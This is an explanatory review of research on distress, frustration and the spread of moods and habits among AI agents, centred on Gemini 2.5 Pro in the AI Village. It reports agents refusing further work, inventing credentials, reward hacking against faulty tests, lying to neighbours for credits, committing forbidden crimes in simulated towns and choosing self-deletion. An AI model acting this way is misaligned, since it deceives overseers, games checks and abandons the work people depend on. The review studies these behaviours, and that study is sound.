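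The updates evidently didn't fix the problem for the Village's agent, which was still getting stuck on SOS messages in June 2026. It may have been running on a version without the updates.

### Long runs by a single agent

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), published in February 2025, before the AI Village began, is the closest thing to a Village with one agent. It had models run a simulated vending machine business. The agent ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. It could keep notes, but otherwise saw only the last 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of its own history. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time and covered weeks or months of simulated time. The agent could correspond with suppliers, whose replies were written by a language model, but it had no contact with anyone in its own situation.

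Many of the breakdowns began with the same small mistake. An agent read the expected delivery date in an email and assumed the goods had arrived that morning. It sent its helper, a second program, to fill the machine while the goods were still on their way, and the helper reported an error that the agent could have resolved by waiting.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the system had failed. It emailed a nonexistent executive team for urgent help, then announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it reported an "automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It refused to work for the rest of the run, which was almost 700 messages.

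Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly thought a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, and threatened "total nuclear legal intervention". In one email it complained of 77 consecutive days of fees. The model could see only a short stretch of its past, but because it repeated the accusation daily, it always had a recent copy in view. In the Village, an agent's notes keep its earlier claims in view in much the same way.

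Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, begged for something to do and asked whether it was "forever trapped in this digital prison". It then began to narrate itself in the third person as a listless agent. While doing so, it reread an old email, noticed the date, realized that the goods had arrived and went back to selling. Backlund and Petersson found few such recoveries.

Full memory doesn't seem to explain why the agents broke down. Across nine models, the day an agent's memory filled up was only weakly correlated with the day its sales stopped (0.167). Nine data points are too few to rule out a connection, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically kept making sales for 51 simulated days after its memory was full.

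*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes Claude Sonnet 3.5 controlling a small wheeled robot whose battery was running down while its charging dock malfunctioned. After two failed attempts to dock, the model sensibly suggested checking for obstacles. By the twenty-third attempt it was writing up a therapy session for "docking anxiety", and by the twenty-fifth it was writing a musical. Much of the text is plainly comic, and a careful annotator might not count it as distress. Claude Sonnet 3.5 is also an old model, and newer ones may behave better. The team couldn't reproduce the behaviour in newer models, though Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failure.

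*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing a Pokémon game. When its team was low on health, the model's thoughts kept returning to the need to heal or escape, and its reasoning became visibly worse. For stretches it forgot it had a tool for finding its way. The report calls this "Agent Panic". It also says fixations on delusions were not uncommon and attributes them partly to guidance from a second copy of Gemini, so the model was not working entirely alone.

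Agents can also break down without any emotional language. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines a "meltdown" as a shift from coherent but wrong behaviour to loops, self-contradiction and invented tool results. It detects meltdowns by measuring how varied an agent's recent tool calls are, without looking at mood.

### Controlled tests of rejection

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) measured how often models express frustration when they are told over several turns that their answer to a task is wrong. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and others were ordinary questions. The tests covered Google's Gemini 2.5 models and its smaller open Gemma models, along with Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo models. Each model produced about 4,000 responses. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high.

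In the eight-turn puzzles, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached a high score, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Pro's language was milder than Gemma's. In its worst puzzle response, which scored 6, it called its performance "abysmal" and apologised for wasting the user's time.

Individual scores may be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5's worst puzzle response also scored 6, even though the published excerpt is a page of arithmetic that includes the word "FORBIDDEN!" But a second judge scored a sample of the responses, and 78% of its ratings were within a point of the first judge's. Errors of that size can't explain the gap between 70% and 1%.

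Soligo and colleagues then changed one thing at a time to see what Gemma was reacting to.

| What Gemma saw | Mean frustration on puzzles | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections and its own earlier replies | 1.5 at turn 1, 5.5 at turn 8 | About 80% at turn 5 |
| "Continue" or "Okay" in place of rejections | Flat at about 1.7 | Almost none |
| Rejections, with its own replies hidden | Rose from 1.7 to 3.4 | About 14% by turn 5 |
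| The whole history pasted into one message | 5.7 at turn 8 | 77% at turn 8 |

Gemma's frustration grew mainly when someone told it that it was wrong, and grew far more when Gemma could reread its own reactions. Whether those reactions appeared as conversation turns or as pasted text made little difference. Agents in the AI Village also get their history as pasted text.

The "Continue" result seems at odds with *Vending-Bench*, where the only standing instruction was to continue the mission and agents still broke down. This is probably because the vending agents kept getting bad news from their surroundings, such as error reports and falling balances, while Gemma got no sign that the puzzle was still unsolved. If that's right, a failed test or an unchanged screenshot can have the same effect as a person saying "wrong", but nobody tested this directly.

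The difference between families seems to arise during post-training, which turns a base model that has only learned to predict text into an assistant. Soligo and colleagues had base and finished models continue the same neutral opening of a reply. The finished Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations and its base model in 2%, while the finished Qwen and OLMo models never did. Nobody outside Google can repeat the comparison for Gemini, because its base models aren't public.

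In *Gemma Gets Help* (2026), Shah extended the rejections to 20 turns and told Gemma that it could type a command to delete itself if it got too frustrated. Gemma typed the command in 49% of runs on maths puzzles and 36% of runs on ordinary requests, but almost never when the user accepted its answers. These figures don't show how often Gemma would bring up deletion unprompted, because the instruction mentioned frustration and offered deletion as a response to it.

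Some of Shah's transcripts also contain a small persecution story, in which Gemma sometimes accused the user of sadism ("You are actively enjoying this") and sometimes decided, correctly, that it was in a test.

### Training fixes and newer models

Soligo and colleagues largely removed the behaviour from Gemma with very little training. They collected 280 pairs of responses, each with one calm and one frustrated response to the same puzzle, and used direct preference optimisation, a method that shifts a model towards the preferred response in each pair. High-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including those with no puzzles, and scores on maths and reasoning held up. Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm responses didn't work. Adding reassurance to the prompt didn't work either, and 10.5% of responses were still highly frustrated.

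The retraining is better at preventing a spiral of frustration than at stopping one that has already begun. When the researchers started the retrained model partway through an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. The retraining may also be less effective for an agent whose prompt opens with pages of its own complaints.

Once Gemma was frustrated, Shah rewrote its earlier replies in a neutral tone and resumed the rejections, but high frustration returned within five to seven turns. Frustration stayed fairly low in the hidden-replies test, but that test hid every reply, whereas Shah rewrote the history once and then let new frustrated replies build up. Retraining the model on 1,868 calm targets worked much better, cutting self-deletion to zero on maths and 1.6% on ordinary requests.

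Dhoot and Shah found in *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma* (2026) that Gemma 4, Google's next open model, still became more frustrated with each rejection, but much less so than Gemma 3, and that it never deleted itself. When they rewrote its first six replies to sound frustrated, its next replies calmed down immediately. They don't know what Google changed. Gemma 4 may have learned mainly to keep frustration out of its text, but its reasoning was even calmer than its replies, which is slight evidence against this.

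Claude models also produce distress language. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", and Soligo and colleagues say the report found signs of distress when the model's reasoning was in conflict. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on distress after failed tasks.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

All these tests score the words that models write. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) instead studied the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has also worked in the Village. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded its activity on those stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting pattern is called an emotion vector.

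The researchers then gave the model programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. In one transcript, the activity of the "desperate" vector rose as the tests failed, was high while the model considered a trick to pass them without solving the task, and fell once the trick worked.

To test whether the vector affected the model's behavior, they strengthened or weakened it while the model worked. The model cheated about 5% of the time when the vector was weakened and about 70% when it was strengthened. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect.

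In one example, the model cheated with the "desperate" vector turned up, but its text showed no clear sign of emotion. With the "calm" vector turned down, it wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." So a count of distress language could miss a state that affects what an agent does. The Claude agents in the Village may sound more composed than their internal states are, although this evidence comes from artificial changes to one model.

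Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that the model keeps an emotional state in lasting internal activity. The vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including other people's, and the model can look back at earlier passages. They stress that their findings don't imply the model feels anything. If Gemini works the same way, any mood it carries from one Village session to the next must be in the text it receives, mostly its notes and the chat.

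### Shared and unshared features

Most features of the Village episodes have a counterpart in a model working alone.

| Feature | Lone model | Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Village |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reproach | "I am a disgrace" | Called its bug catalogue "flawed constructs" of its own making |
| Loops | 86 repetitions in one session | "I will wait", hundreds of times |
| Giving up | "I quit", a business declared closed | Withdrew from the chess tournament |
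| Calling itself trapped | "Digital prison" | The plea |
| Misattribution | A late delivery taken for a system failure | Misclicks taken for bugs |
| Appeal for help | Emails to simulated executives | An article on the open web |
| Imagined wrongdoer | Cyber criminals, a thieving supplier | An adversary in the system |
| Persistence | Months of simulated time, hours of real time | Weeks for the adversary, over a year for blaming its computer |
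| Disputes | With a simulated supplier or a user | With other agents who could use its computer |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working alone, invented a crime within 18 simulated days, so an imagined adversary may not take months with other agents to develop. Gemini's plea isn't far outside the range of lone models either, since it came after about 20 hours of the merchandise contest, only a few times the length of a *Vending-Bench* run. No lone model in these tests published its appeal, but the vending agents could only send email, and Gemini in Cursor was editing code.

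Persistence is more likely to be something new. Gemini stayed on guard against the adversary for weeks, across many fresh sessions. But none of the tests of models working alone ran for months of real time, so they can't show that a lone agent with the same notes would have dropped the story.

The clearest difference between the lone models and those in the AI Village is whether others could check their claims. Haiku's supplier could answer its emails but couldn't look in its storeroom. In June 2026, AI Village reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro diagnosed an older Gemini model with "game-induced delusion", and other agents checked the network themselves. The lone models had no other agents who could check their claims or might have come to share their false beliefs.

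## Experiments and other agent communities as tests of spread

Testing whether one agent's despair affects the others would require running the same agents with and without contact. The Village nearly always runs them with contact. When several agents there complain about their computers, they may be echoing Gemini 2.5 Pro, or they may all have used the same awkward website.

It also matters whether beliefs, moods or behavior spread. A belief spreads when other agents accept one agent's false claim, as GLM-5.2 did when Claude Opus 4.5 blamed a possible intruder for its own message. A mood spreads when other agents take on one agent's emotional tone, whether or not they believe what it says. Agents can also copy another agent's behavior without sharing its beliefs or tone.

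### The Village's side runs

AI Digest sometimes experiments by starting an extra copy of the Village or running one agent by itself. Tekofsky has described a few of these side runs. The team didn't design any of them to test distress, but two come close to the comparison such a test would need.

In one experiment, the team repeated a goal in which the agents competed to play the most games in a week. In the original run, agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. In the repeats, the agents couldn't share information in the chat, and they stuck with whatever game they tried first. This is good evidence that chat messages change what agents do, although these messages spread a useful tip rather than despair.

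The same goal could also have tested whether complaints spread. According to *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried around twenty games in the original run and declared them all broken. It had been doing very well at one of them, an idle game, which needs almost no input from the player. If Gemini also gave up on its games without the chat, its giving up didn't depend on having other agents to complain to. If the other agents reported fewer broken games when they couldn't hear from Gemini, that would suggest its complaints had spread. Tekofsky reports neither result, and doesn't say whether Gemini took part in the repeats.

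In another side village, where the agents started with empty memories, Tekofsky asked each model to open a Twitter account. The Claude models refused or stopped at a CAPTCHA, and GPT-5 kept trying. o3 made up a handle and a password and reported them as real. It had also invented data in the main Village, so it evidently didn't need months of notes to develop the habit. A similar test would do much to answer Tekofsky's question about a fresh copy of Gemini. It would give Gemini an empty memory and a hard-to-use online shop, and measure how soon it blames the computer.

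Tekofsky had also noticed that agents almost never expressed surprise in the chat, so agents in a parallel village, starting with fresh memories, were told to surprise each other as much as they could. They soon began building random number calculators. Because they were told to cause surprise rather than express it, the result is little evidence about whether a mood can spread.

The team has also given Village goals to single agents, which typically did about as well as the whole Village. This comparison measured productivity, not whether agents complain more or less when they work alone.

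### Alarm in a simulated crowd

The most direct test of whether mood spreads between agents is a crowd simulation from July 2026. In *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) placed up to 26 agents in simulated spaces such as a concert and a building being evacuated. Each agent has a fixed personality and a mood made up of two numbers between −1 and 1. Valence is how pleasant the agent's state is, and arousal is how worked up it is.

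About every three seconds, a language model receives the agent's personality, mood and recent memories, along with a description of what its neighbours are doing. The model returns a target mood and chooses a facial expression, a gesture, a sound and a way of moving. The software then moves the agent's mood halfway to the target:

*new mood = ½ × old mood + ½ × target mood*

An agent with a valence of 0 and a target of −0.8 moves to −0.4, then to −0.6 if the model repeats the target. Neighbours can see the agent cower or hear it scream, but they can't see its numbers.

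In one scenario, agents stood around in an 80-metre lane while four of them panicked at one end. The alarm travelled at about a metre per second and weakened as it went. Among agents within 12 metres of the source, 97% panicked at some point, compared with 15% of those 48 to 60 metres away.

Durupinar then ran the same crowds with and without the ability to perceive each other's expressions, a comparison the Village lacks. Agents that could see and hear their neighbours were in a panic 60% of the time, compared with 9% for agents that couldn't. The 60% is oddly high, since only about two in five agents ever panicked in the main set of runs, so something else may have differed between the two sets. But the comparison used matched crowds, and a drop that large is hard to explain unless the expressions spread the panic.

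Calm agents reduced panic only a little in the evacuation. Durupinar replaced four of the 24 agents with calm, organised ones that called out reassurance almost constantly, and the others' time in panic fell from 77% to 69%. Their visible signs of alarm fell further, from 46% to 31%, so the crowd looked calmer than its mood scores would suggest. Durupinar suggests that alarm outweighs reassurance when an agent perceives both. The agents who talked Gemini out of its adversary theory in June 2026 had an advantage over these calm agents because they could suggest a test showing that the network worked.

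A crowd could also panic without one agent starting it. Durupinar removed the panicking agent, kept an ambiguous alarm and varied how anxious the agents' personalities were. The calmest crowd was in panic 30% of the time and the most anxious one 92%. Neighbours' alarm still made the panic worse, but it began with agents of similar temperament in the same situation. The same may be true of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which catalogued imaginary bugs together in December 2025.

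All these results came from one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When Durupinar repeated the lane scenario with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, no other agent panicked in any of 20 runs. The four agents at the end of the lane showed hardly any alarm, so the others had no panic to respond to. It is unknown whether GPT-4o mini agents would panic if their neighbours showed more alarm.

Durupinar built these agents to have moods, which is the biggest difference from the Village. The software stores each agent's mood and prompts the agent to update it every three seconds, describing the neighbours' expressions each time. Durupinar accepts that this design makes some contagion inevitable, and treats the pattern of the spread as the finding. Village agents get no such regular prompts, and come across other agents' complaints while working on something else.

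### Moods that last

Durupinar's agents remember only their last six events, or about 20 seconds, so they can't show whether a mood would last until the next day. *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that in simulated agents it usually doesn't. The paper calls this "emotional amnesia". For example, an agent may argue with someone, meet them again later, and behave as if nothing had happened.

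Their solution is to store the emotion separately. Each agent has scores for pleasure, arousal and dominance (how much in control it feels). The software turns the scores into a short description, adds it to the agent's prompt and saves the emotion with each new memory. The scores halve every two simulated hours, so an emotion that nothing renewed would shrink to a sixty-fourth of its original strength over the 12 simulated hours of a run.

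Fu and colleagues compared these agents with ordinary ones that remembered events but stored no emotion. Language-model judges rated the new agents' emotional continuity about twice as high. Other effects depended on the model. Empathy scores rose by 28% for GPT-5.2 but fell by about 6% for a Grok model, which may have focused too much on its own state.

The Village has no such system, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro went on writing for weeks as though it were under attack. Its notes may unintentionally do part of what Fu and colleagues did deliberately. When an agent records that it was "forged in public failure", the note carries the tone into the next session along with the fact. The notes also don't fade over time, so a complaint stays at full strength until the agent rewrites it. In a remark that Kozobarich quotes, DeepSeek-V3.2 expected to believe its own memory the next day and "act as though the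 compression is lossless".

An agent whose notes contain less emotion, such as Claude Opus 4.7, may well forget its earlier moods, which would make Gemini's lasting moods the exception in the Village.

### Cheating that spreads

The largest study of spread between agents is about cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the plan for each one in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

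Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which one of the Village's quietest agents also uses. Agents in teams could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted that code. The figures below come from several of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
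| A teammate's cheat, accepted by the system | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Some of the cheating had nothing to do with teammates. In one experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that didn't receive it cheated in 4 of 68. Without this comparison, being in a team would have seemed to make agents cheat. The Village's agents also share most of their instructions, so a habit common to several of them may come from the prompt.

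Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. Among agents that stayed in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, cheating spread through networks of 256 agents, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

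This is some evidence that notes alone aren't enough to keep a bad habit going. But Vaid's agents wrote notes on one short task and passed them on once, while Gemini has passed its notes on thousands of times and keeps returning to the same kinds of website.

Warnings helped most when they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the file didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, 61 of 80 agents copied it. One honest agent's warning in the chat cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents copied it even after a warning. If false beliefs spread similarly, it would help to question a bug report before other agents build on it.

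Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts, and reported the faulty test every time.

None of this shows mood spreading between agents. An agent has a practical reason to copy a cheat that gets it past a test it can't otherwise pass, but it gains nothing by copying another agent's gloom. Vaid didn't measure the tone of the agents' messages, and an agent can copy a cheat without sounding gloomy.

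### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents can post, opened in January 2026. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang et al., 2026) collected about a million posts and three million comments by 148,000 agents from the site's first month, and used a language model to label the emotions in a selection of these and in text from Reddit. The agents expressed more joy and trust and less anger than the humans.

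The study also looked at conflict, which it defined as open hostility towards another user. Conflict was about as common in the agents' posts as in the humans', but much rarer in their comments. Most hostile comments got no reply, and the replies were mostly neutral, so agents didn't join in the hostility as people do on Reddit.

Hostility did cluster within threads. After a hostile post, 13.7% of the comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% after other posts. After a hostile first comment, the figure was 25.9%, compared with 11.1% after other first comments. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but a provocative topic could have produced both the hostile opening and the hostile comments that followed.

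The study provides little evidence about despair, because a plea for help isn't hostile to anyone and so wouldn't count as conflict. Moods also have less chance to spread on Moltbook than in the Village, because about two-thirds of posts got no comments and long exchanges were very rare. More than half of the posts were entries in a token-trading scheme, written in a fixed computer format. Humans also started many of the site's viral episodes, according to research that Feng and colleagues cite, so an agent's desperate post might have been its owner's idea.

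Of the agents studied, 71% drifted further from the persona in their profile after their most popular post. Some of this would have happened anyway, since agents drifted over time, but attention may have added to it. This finding may be more relevant to Gemini, whose most dramatic posts in the Village brought it help from staff and other agents. Nobody has tested whether this help encouraged it to write more of them.

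### Emergence AI's towns

The closest equivalent to the AI Village is a set of simulated towns that the company Emergence AI ran in spring 2026. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns of ten agents each, which ran for up to 15 days. The agents had to earn credits to stay alive, and could die of hunger or be voted out. They could make laws and write blog posts. They could also punch, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade these three acts.

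| Model running the agents | Survivors after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 237 or 352 |

Emergence AI's paper gives the lower figure for the mixed town, and its web report, *Emergence World*, gives the higher one. The company ran each town several times and published one representative run, so the two figures may come from different runs.

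The web report describes an agent called Mira, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash in the mixed town and cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Huxiu's *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭* (2026), a Chinese news article, retells the story and adds the events before the vote. Mira and another Gemini agent, Flora, had declared themselves romantic partners. On the fifth day, Flora burned down the town hall and the library, and Mira burned down the police station. The other agents drafted a law to expel them. By the time of the vote, Mira's relationship with Flora was also failing.

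In its diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". This reads more like Gemini 2.5 Pro's calm farewell of November 2026 than like the Village's plea, since Mira wasn't asking for help or complaining of being trapped. Both agents ran on Google models.

The town's rules allowed removal by vote, and other agents had put Mira's removal on the ballot. Mira took an available option, like the Gemma model that deleted itself when a researcher gave it a command that would do it. Emergence AI, however, presents the vote as a milestone in which an agent took part in its own termination. The report doesn't mention any other agent following Mira's example.

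The survivors seem to have kept busy. A Claude agent called Lovely built a monument to the dead and published a statistical study of aggression in the town. The three remaining agents also spent several days preparing to welcome a new resident, which never arrived. The company chose which examples to publish, so they can't rule out despair elsewhere in the logs.

Emergence AI also says that the Claude agents were peaceful in their own town but picked up theft and intimidation from their neighbours in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues count only three crimes in 8,168 actions by Claude agents, all by the same agent, though this count leaves out intimidation. The Grok agents showed a much larger change in the opposite direction, with crimes making up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Calmer neighbours may have restrained them, but Emergence AI says that its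 results aren't causal claims.

In the Gemini town, agents kept up elaborate stories that nothing in the town's records supported. Akkil and colleagues call this "shared hallucination". The beliefs could have spread from agent to agent, but all ten agents ran on the same model, so each might have come up with similar stories by itself.

Agents in the towns also pleaded for help, and some of them lied. They told their neighbours that they had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent them one, while the town's ledger showed that they still had some. The Claude town had 18 confirmed cases of this, more than the other towns put together, although Fortune (2026) described it as a stable democracy without crime. A search for desperate messages would pick up these pleas, even though the agents just wanted credits. Gemini's plea in 2025 was also factually wrong, but there is no sign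 that Gemini knew it.

### Differences from the Village

| Setting | Length | Memory | Tasks | Evidence on despair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Village | 20 months so far | Notes that agents write themselves | Real computers and websites | A plea, a manifesto and many complaints |
| Village side runs | Not stated | Empty in at least two | Real websites and games | None reported |
| Durupinar | One to three minutes | Last six events | Simulated crowds | Panic spreads when agents have built-in moods |
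| Fu and colleagues | 12 simulated hours | Events with emotions attached | Simulated town | Moods last longer if stored, despair not tested |
| Vaid | A few short rounds | Shared file, sometimes notes | Set programming problems | Not measured |
| Feng and colleagues | One month | Depends on the owner's software | Real discussion site | Not measured |
| Akkil and colleagues | 15 days | Automatic log, diary, relationship labels | Simulated town with real news and weather | One vote for self-removal |

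Even the towns were brief compared with the Village. The two Claude agents in the mixed town took about 4,000 actions each, while Gemini 2.5 Pro has taken more than 350,000 in the Village. The towns also kept an automatic log of events that agents could consult, while the Village's search tool covers only what agents wrote in the chat.

A side village could provide the missing test. AI Digest could give a copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro its notes from early June 2026, when it believed in the adversary, and put it in a chat with agents with empty memories. It would also run the same agents without Gemini. If they reported more imaginary faults when Gemini was in the chat, its beliefs had probably spread. If they also wrote about themselves more desperately, its mood had probably spread too. Another run with Gemini's memory wiped would show how much depended on its notes. This test may no longer be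 possible if the Village lost access to the model when Google retired it on 1 December.

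## Explanations and how the evidence bears on them

Gemini 2.5 Pro's distress has four plausible causes, and in the Village all of them could have been present at once.

| Explanation | How it would work | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Training leaves the model prone to distress language after failures | Fresh copies write it too, alone and in other software |
| Memory | The agent's notes record misses as faults, so it expects more faults | Wiping the notes removes the suspicion, and another model that reads them becomes suspicious |
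| Role | The model continues the character it finds in its prompt | The same facts in flat prose produce a calmer agent |
| Peers | Other agents' messages confirm or encourage the complaints | Complaints fall when the agent works alone or among sceptics |

### A disposition of the model

Carrigan uses "trait" to mean a tendency to respond in similar ways under similar circumstances. On that definition, a model can be prone to despair without being gloomy all the time, so Gemini's calmer months of writing fiction and poems aren't evidence that it lacks a tendency to despair.

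The best evidence for one comes from the rejection tests by Soligo and colleagues, in which the models had no notes, no peers and no desktop to struggle with. In its most frustrated responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used expressions little stronger than "ugh" and "argh", while GPT-5.2's responses were almost entirely technical. The Gemini models tended to describe their own work with words such as "unacceptable" and "inexcusable". Gemini 2.5 Flash once announced that it would no longer respond to messages telling it that it was wrong, which resembles the larger Gemini's withdrawal from the chess tournament.

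In *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky calls Gemini 2.5 "getting sad" a relatively stable trait, because people outside the Village had seen it too. Kozobarich and Horwitz showed their essay to a Gemini model, which replied that it would "probably" become a Bug Czar in the right context. That reply is very weak evidence, since models tend to agree with what they have just read.

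A fixed disposition can't explain why the agent changed. As far as anyone has reported, the same model wrote the plea in July 2025, the manifesto in June 2026 and the poems in October 2026, so something in its circumstances must have caused the change.

The rejection tests show that Gemini models write dramatically about failure, but not that a fresh one would tend to blame its surroundings, whereas Gemini mostly blamed its computer in the Village. A user in these tests tells the model that its answer is wrong, so the model has little to blame but itself.

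How accurately an agent clicks also depends on its model. An agent that often misses buttons has more failures to write about, whatever its disposition, so a fair test of disposition has to separate how often a model fails from how it reacts to failure.

### Notes that turn errors into expectations

An agent that has logged a run of interface errors comes to expect more of them, and Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* uses an example to show why that expectation is hard to correct. Suppose the agent's notes list 37 such errors, and it records its next misclick as the 38th. If a human then explains that the agent clicked in the wrong place, the explanation is one line against 38 errors. When the agent next has to shorten its notes, the errors look like the main thing to keep.

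*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports the closest controlled test. The test used 256 invented recurring jobs, such as sending invoices, each with two interchangeable tools. In the log of past runs, one tool had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In a scripted previous run, the better tool failed by chance, and a model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the latest result and one note, and chose a tool.

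The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson from the chance failure, compared with 0.4% when given an irrelevant note, although the log in front of them still showed which tool was better. The lesson had almost no effect when the latest result was a success, with models choosing the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. In the Village, a note about buggy software might similarly do little harm until the agent next misses a button.

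The effect was also much larger (18 percentage points rather than 4) when the log didn't state that failures were independent one-off events. Village agents have even less information, because they have no reliable log of how often a button works or how often they miss it.

Susceptibility varied a lot between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of six that carried the chance failure into the next decision, while for the three Claude and two GPT models any effect was below 10 points. The same kind of note may therefore mislead one model but not another, depending on the model's disposition. Nakayashiki had each model read only its own lessons, so we can't tell from the study whether Gemini writes worse lessons or relies on them too much. If Gemini 3.8 Flash has been answering in Gemini 2.5 Pro's place since 1 December, one susceptible model may have inherited another's old notes.

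Repeated rewriting can spoil notes even when everything that goes into them is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes and gave it the correct answers to learn from. When it updated its notes after each puzzle, it could solve only about half of them by the tenth round. When it wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all of them. Part of the problem was that lessons lost the conditions under which they held. For example, a note that "this button fails when the name is too long" can easily become "this button fails".

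False claims can also survive the rewriting, a problem that *KEEPER* (2026) calls "self-consistency bias". *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) argues that even deleting a claim may not get rid of it. A faulty rule shapes what the agent does, and the agent then derives the same rule again from the record of its actions. Suppose Gemini deletes a note saying that a website is broken. If it has spent the past week avoiding the site, its recent history contains only workarounds, and it may well conclude from them that the site is broken. So far, the only evidence that this happens in practice is an association between earlier and later rules.

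Staff found one case in the Village where an agent made a note more alarming by shortening it. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's memory contained a long list of discussion threads it had to avoid, to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". Gemini had originally marked the threads because agents there were talking in circles and it didn't want to waste time posting. It added the warning about collapse when it compressed its notes.

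The memory explanation does not easily account for cases where the notes had been corrected. By late summer 2025, according to Tekofsky, Gemini's memory included prompts to itself not to get discouraged and not to blame technical problems on outside causes, but the bug catalogue still followed. In June 2026, a week after Gemini retracted its adversary theory, its notes still contained the retraction, but it was reporting bugs again.

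*Improve your memory!* (AI Digest, 2026) quotes a reason Claude Opus 4.7 suggested in May 2026, after it sent duplicate feedback despite a rule against this in its notes: "rules in memory don't run themselves". An agent has to remember to apply a rule at the right moment, whereas the next missed click is enough to bring back an expectation of failure. If that's right, a correction in the notes affects the agent less than an old complaint of the same length.

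Tekofsky states the organisers' open question as "Would a fresh Gemini instance develop the same pattern, or was this path-dependent?" Nobody has published a test. A fresh copy would probably misclick about as often. It would probably also write dramatically when it got stuck, since Gemini does that in coding tools without months of notes. It is much less clear whether it would come to believe in an adversary. Gemini complained about Firefox's password manager early on, during the merchandise contest, but it had already been accumulating notes for two months, so the complaint doesn't show whether a fresh copy would start by blaming its computer.

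### Continuing a role

A language model produces text that fits what came before. When its prompt contains a week of reports from a sentry under siege, another such report is a natural continuation. This role explanation is about where an agent's voice comes from. It differs from the memory explanation because an agent can be wrong about its computer and still write in a flat voice, as GPT-5.4 did about its "dead button".

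Soligo and colleagues tested something close to this by cutting off extremely frustrated replies and having models continue them. None of the models consistently recovered. But a model has little chance to change course within a single reply, whereas a Village agent gets a new screenshot after every action. Gemma 4, a newer model, replied calmly at once after researchers planted frustrated replies in its history, so a model doesn't have to keep up a role just because its prompt contains one.

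Tekofsky distinguishes two versions of Gemini from 2025, both of which believe the interface has bugs. The discouraged one gives up on reading its email, while the one that sees itself as a "plucky hero" battling the bugs keeps trying and may eventually answer. This is a joking observation by someone who had watched a lot of the Village, not an experiment, but it suggests that a better role could make an agent more persistent without correcting its mistaken beliefs.

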